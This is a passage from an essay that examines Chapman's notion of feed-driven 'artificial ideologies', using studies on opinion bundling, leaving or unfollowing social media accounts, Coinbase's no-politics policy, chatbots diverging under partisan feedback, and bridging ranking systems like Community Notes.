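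Such bundles can be arbitrary. In two experiments, Michael Macy and colleagues (2019) asked 4,581 Democrats and Republicans about issues on which neither party had an established position. They divided the participants into parallel groups. In some groups, people answered alone, while in others they could see which party had favored each position so far. When people could see this, later partisans followed the direction set by a few early answers, and the parties moved further apart. The party that supported a given position in one group might oppose it in another.

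This result gives Chapman some support, since it shows partisans adopting positions simply because of who took them first. But the experiment did not need a recommender engine. It needed only a running tally of what each party thought, which a party leader or a talk-radio host can supply. A ranked feed might supply it faster and on many more subjects, in which case engines would accelerate something people already do.

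The shift that Gauthier and colleagues measured on X is perhaps the closest thing to a real-world case. Ranking moved people toward prioritizing inflation, immigration and crime, rejecting the criminal investigations into Donald Trump, and holding more pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine. No principle obviously connects worry about inflation with dislike of Zelensky. But conservative activists were already promoting this combination, and the engine helped them reach an audience. To show that an engine had created a bundle, researchers would need to find opinions that started to predict one another among people with ranked feeds before any party or activist had paired them, and none of these experiments tested for that.

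### Chatbots that learn from their audiences

Companies refine chatbots partly on users' reactions, so a similar feedback loop could operate without a feed. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) describes how people with different politics might choose different chatbots, each chatbot might learn from its own users, and the growing differences might affect which one people choose next. An earlier experiment found some evidence of the initial sorting. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to pick Grok, and Democrats were more likely to pick Claude, even when the researchers paid them for accurate answers.

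To test the learning step, the researchers trained pairs of identical language models, one on simulated feedback that was 90% Democratic and the other on feedback that was 90% Republican. They then asked both models survey questions that neither had seen in training and on which the parties differ widely. The two models in a pair chose different answers on 12% to 41% of the questions, depending on the model family. The researchers meant the 90/10 split as a stress test, and real audiences are less lopsided.

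When the researchers left a whole subject, such as economic policy, out of the training, some pairs of models still split on it along party lines. The models had learned which opinions are bundled together, much as Converse thought voters do. In a small trial with one model, training both copies on the same pooled feedback reduced their disagreement from 32% of questions to 4%.

This experiment changed only models, so it doesn't show whether users would take on the views of the chatbot they had picked. The researchers studied people's later choices between diverging chatbots only in a simulation.

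## What would spurning an artificial ideology involve, and would it help?

Chapman warns that artificial ideologies may cause social collapse "if not tackled head-on." The notes to the chapter's audio edition, reprinted in My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast Fluidity*, link to two texts that suggest how to tackle them. "Vaster Than Ideology," an essay from *Meaningness*, is part of Chapman's advice on how a person should hold beliefs. "Coinbase Is A Mission Focused Company," a statement that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase published in 2020, sets out what the company will allow at work.

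### Holding beliefs more loosely

Chapman argued against ideologies before he wrote *Better without AI*. In *Meaningness*, he uses "eternalism" for the mistaken idea that everything has a definite meaning, fixed by an outside ordering principle. He thinks religions and political ideologies reinforce this idea by promising a certainty they can't deliver and keeping up the illusion that people understand ethics and politics. They also deny what he calls "nebulosity," the vague and shifting quality of meaning. He doesn't want disappointed believers to decide that nothing matters, which he thinks would make them miserable and ineffective. He recommends open-ended curiosity and believes people can learn skills for escaping false certainty.

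In the earlier example, a user's feed has tied gas stoves to a foreign war. A user following this advice would ask what they actually know about stoves, then what they know about the war, instead of adopting the opposing camp's bundle of views. They might end up with a firm opinion on one and none on the other.

Psychologists have tested a simple exercise of this kind. Philip Fernbach and colleagues (2013) asked people to explain, step by step, how a policy they supported or opposed would work. People then rated their own understanding lower and took more moderate positions. When Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio (2021) repeated the experiments with about 1,000 people, participants again rated their understanding lower, but their positions did not become more moderate. Chapman has a longer practice in mind than one exercise, but the result suggests that people can lose the illusion of understanding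 without giving up the ideology.

The older advice in *Meaningness* also fits artificial ideologies poorly. The systems it criticizes are supposed to rest on a foundation, so believers who see that the foundation is flawed have a reason to leave. An artificial ideology has no such foundation, so someone who picked up several opinions because the same people were angry about all of them may not care when told that nothing connects them.

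### Taking away the data or the engine

Two of the book's other recommended actions would spare individuals some of this work. Ending digital surveillance would remove the records that recommender engines use to tell users apart. In the earlier example of issues A and B, 14% of all users would have reacted to the post about B and 20% to the recipe. Without a record of who had reacted to A, the engine would have shown everyone the recipe, and the bundle would never have formed.

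European law already goes some way in this direction. Since 2023, the European Union's Digital Services Act has required the largest platforms to offer at least one feed that doesn't depend on profiling the user. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram choose such a feed and stay on it, because the apps kept switching them back to the profiled one.

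Chapman's other proposed action goes further than this one. According to Chartable's summary of the chapter on AI as "net harmful," he wants people to shut down existing and near-future AI systems, and "not pussyfoot around hoping they can somehow be made safe." If recommender engines were shut down, nobody would need to resist their output.

### What happens when people leave or unfollow

The most thorough way to spurn a feed is to quit the platform. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott et al., 2020) reports an experiment that paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. In a sample of about 1,700 people, those who left gained an hour of free time a day and felt slightly happier. Their score on an index of political polarization fell by 0.16 standard deviations, mainly because their policy views became less partisan and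 they saw less news slanted toward their own side. Their feelings about the two parties didn't clearly change. Their knowledge of current events fell by 0.19 standard deviations.

A much larger experiment did not find the drop in polarization. Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 election, paying some of them to stay off the platform for six weeks. The effects on affective and issue polarization were close to zero, with little statistical uncertainty. Leaving did reduce political participation, mostly online. People may have seen so much of the 2020 campaign elsewhere that leaving one platform made little difference, but the later study's result should count for more because of its size.

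Leaving Facebook seems to have backfired in Bosnia and Herzegovina. Nejla Asimovic and colleagues (2021) paid users there to deactivate their accounts for a week around the anniversary of the Srebrenica genocide. Those who left had a lower opinion of other ethnic groups afterward than those who stayed. The effect seemed to depend on how ethnically mixed a person's town was. For someone who lives among their own group, Facebook may be one of the few places to meet people from other groups, so quitting cuts off that contact as well as exposure to the recommender engine.

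Unfollowing a few accounts has had more encouraging results. Steve Rathje, Jay Van Bavel and colleagues (2024) paid users of X to unfollow hyperpartisan influencers, such as commentators who constantly attack the other party. After a month, these users reported about 23% less animosity toward the other side than a control group did. Nearly half chose not to refollow the accounts after the study, and those who kept them unfollowed still reported less animosity 11 months later. The 11-month result is weaker evidence, because people who chose to stay away may already have been losing interest in partisan conflict. The same team ran all the experiments, so a replication by others would be valuable.

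These results fit Gauthier and colleagues' explanation that switching off X's ranking changed so little because users kept following the activists they had found through it. A reader who wants to take Chapman's advice would probably do better to unfollow some accounts than to switch to a chronological feed and keep following the same ones.

One person's decision hardly affects the engine, though. In the example of A and B, the post about B gets 600 reactions from 2,000 people, so one person leaving reduces the expected number of reactions by 0.3. If the people who leave are mostly moderates, those who remain are more partisan on average, and anyone who judges public opinion by the feed will be less accurate than before.

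People are also reluctant to quit alone. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) asked more than 1,000 college students how much they would have to be paid to give up TikTok for four weeks while their friends kept using it. On average, they wanted $59, but they would have paid $28 to have everyone at their university, including themselves, leave together. Many people apparently stay on a platform they would rather see disappear, which limits what advice to individuals can accomplish.

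### What happened at Coinbase

An organization can act for many people at once. In September 2020, Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, published a statement limiting political activity at the company. An employee walkout over Coinbase's position on Black Lives Matter seems to have prompted it, according to *Coinbase sees 5% of employees depart in wake of politics controversy* (Roberts, 2020). *Crypto firm's "no politics" experiment* (Axios, 2020) quotes the new rules, under which employees would not "debate causes or political candidates internally" or expect the company to represent their personal beliefs. Armstrong argued that such disputes distract and divide a workforce, but he made an exception for politics that affects the company's mission, such as laws on cryptocurrency.

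The rule would appeal to Chapman because the staff share a concrete purpose and don't need to agree about anything else to pursue it. If a feed has led half of them to believe the other half are evil, the rule at least keeps that conflict out of meetings.

*Coinbase says 60 employees are leaving over its apolitical stance* (Shen, 2020) reports that about 60 people, or 5% of the staff, accepted an offer of four to six months' severance pay and left. A year later, Armstrong called the policy one of the most positive changes he had made, and said the company had more than doubled its workforce while its diversity figures had held steady or improved. The software company Basecamp banned political discussion at work in 2021 and lost about a third of its employees. In 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, adopted a similar "mission first" position, which Roberts (2024) describes as an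 unlikely imitation of Coinbase.

We can't tell from this whether the policy made anyone less polarized. Coinbase grew during a cryptocurrency boom, and the employees who objected most had left, so the office would probably have become calmer even if nobody had changed their mind. Nobody appears to have measured what the remaining staff thought of their political opponents, and the staff could still read whatever they liked at home.

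The ban may also have hurt some employees more than others. In *Politics and the Workplace*, a 2024 Stanford teaching case, Schlein, Melvin and colleagues ask whether such bans bring a workforce together or silence marginalized employees. They note that John Russ, Coinbase's highest-ranking Black executive, was among those who left. Coinbase's Paul Grewal conceded to Decrypt that "certain people might be discouraged, candidly."

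### Can anyone be above ideology?

Coinbase also illustrates klangklangston's charge that Chapman's advice flatters people who think they're above politics. The company's stated mission is to "increase economic freedom in the world," a political aim that many socialists would dispute. It later gave more than $70 million to Fairshake, a political action committee that backed candidates friendly to cryptocurrency. The exception in Armstrong's policy allowed this kind of spending, but an employee who wanted to talk about police violence could reasonably say that the company was pursuing its own politics while banning theirs. Hackett (2020) raised the objection in *There is no such thing as 'apolitical culture'* within days of the announcement.

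The political theorist Jason Blakely makes a more general version of this argument. In the *Conclusion* to his book *Lost in Ideology*, he argues that people who believe they can do without ideology only "naively extend its domain." In an essay in The Philosopher, he complains that social scientists treat ideologies as devices for legitimating power and so never ask whether their ethical claims are true. Calling a belief "artificial ideology" carries the same risk of ignoring whether it is true. Someone may come to believe from a ranked feed that a factory is poisoning a river, and the factory may really be poisoning it, however the belief spread.

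Chapman's advice survives this objection if readers take it narrowly. A socialist and a conservative could both refuse opinions that came bundled with their feeds without changing their politics. They might even become a better socialist and a better conservative, since each would have to work out which opinions their principles support. But Chapman's own argument is broader. *Meaningness* criticizes political ideologies in general, and klangklangston complains that the AI book treats older forces such as capitalism as irrelevant now that artificial ideologies have arrived. A reader who accepted all of that would have few principles left for judging the opinions.

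A cause isn't suspect just because it divides people. The civil rights movement was right, though it was polarizing, and in 1966, 63% of Americans told Gallup they had an unfavorable opinion of Martin Luther King Jr. Its supporters could also give reasons that justified their demands, which a bundle of grievances selected by a feed lacks, so the movement doesn't fit Chapman's definition of an artificial ideology. But a workplace that bans divisive subjects doesn't distinguish between the two, and neither does a user who unfollows everyone who sounds angry.

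### Changing what the engine rewards

The writer Cory Doctorow, quoted in a Usable Buildings review of his book, says the damage to the platforms is "the result of specific policy decisions, made by named individuals." If he is right, those people could decide differently. One option is a bridging system, which favors content approved by people who usually disagree. *Signal Boost* (ncase, 2025) describes this as reversing polarization by reversing the algorithm.

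Suppose a platform has 100 users on each side of politics. An insult aimed at one side gets approval from 90 users on the other side and 10 on the insulted side, for a total of 100. A post about repairing a local bridge gets approval from 45 on each side, for a total of 90. An engine that counts approvals puts the insult first. A simple bridging rule multiplies the two approval rates instead:

insult: 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09

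bridge repair: 0.45 × 0.45 ≈ 0.20

The bridge repair now comes first in the feed. The main advantage over abstention is that this changes the feed for everyone, including people who have never thought about artificial ideology, and gives writers who want readers a reason to try to please both sides.

The best-known bridging system is X's Community Notes, in which users write corrections to misleading posts and other users rate them. The software fits a model to the ratings:

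predicted rating = baseline + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The software infers raters' viewpoints from how they have rated other notes, without anyone labeling them as left or right. When only one side likes a note, the software attributes most of that approval to slant. X shows the note to everyone only if its helpfulness, adjusted for slant, passes a threshold.

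Isaac Slaughter and colleagues (2025) found that once a post had a note, people reposted it about 46% less than they otherwise would have. Meta introduced a similar system in the United States in April 2025 as it ended its fact-checking program there, and TikTok followed with Footnotes that July. The weakness is that people on opposite sides rarely agree, especially on the most contested subjects. A 2025 analysis by the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found that more than 90% of the notes people had written never appeared on X.

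All three systems add notes to posts without changing how the feed is ranked. In July 2025, X began a small test that identified ordinary posts liked by people with different perspectives, which is closer to a bridging feed. Stray and colleagues tested related alternative rankings, some of which promoted compassionate or well-reasoned posts, and these had small effects on polarization. Larooij and Törnberg tried a bridging algorithm on their simulated network of language models. It weakened the link between being partisan and getting attention but concentrated attention on fewer users.

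Chapman would presumably object that a bridging system is still a recommender engine, and he wants people to stop hoping that such engines can be made safe. He would have a point, because a bridging system still selects for whatever both sides approve of. That could be support for repairing a bridge, or it could be contempt for a minority too small to count as a side. In 1966, such a system would probably have hidden much of what Martin Luther King Jr. said.
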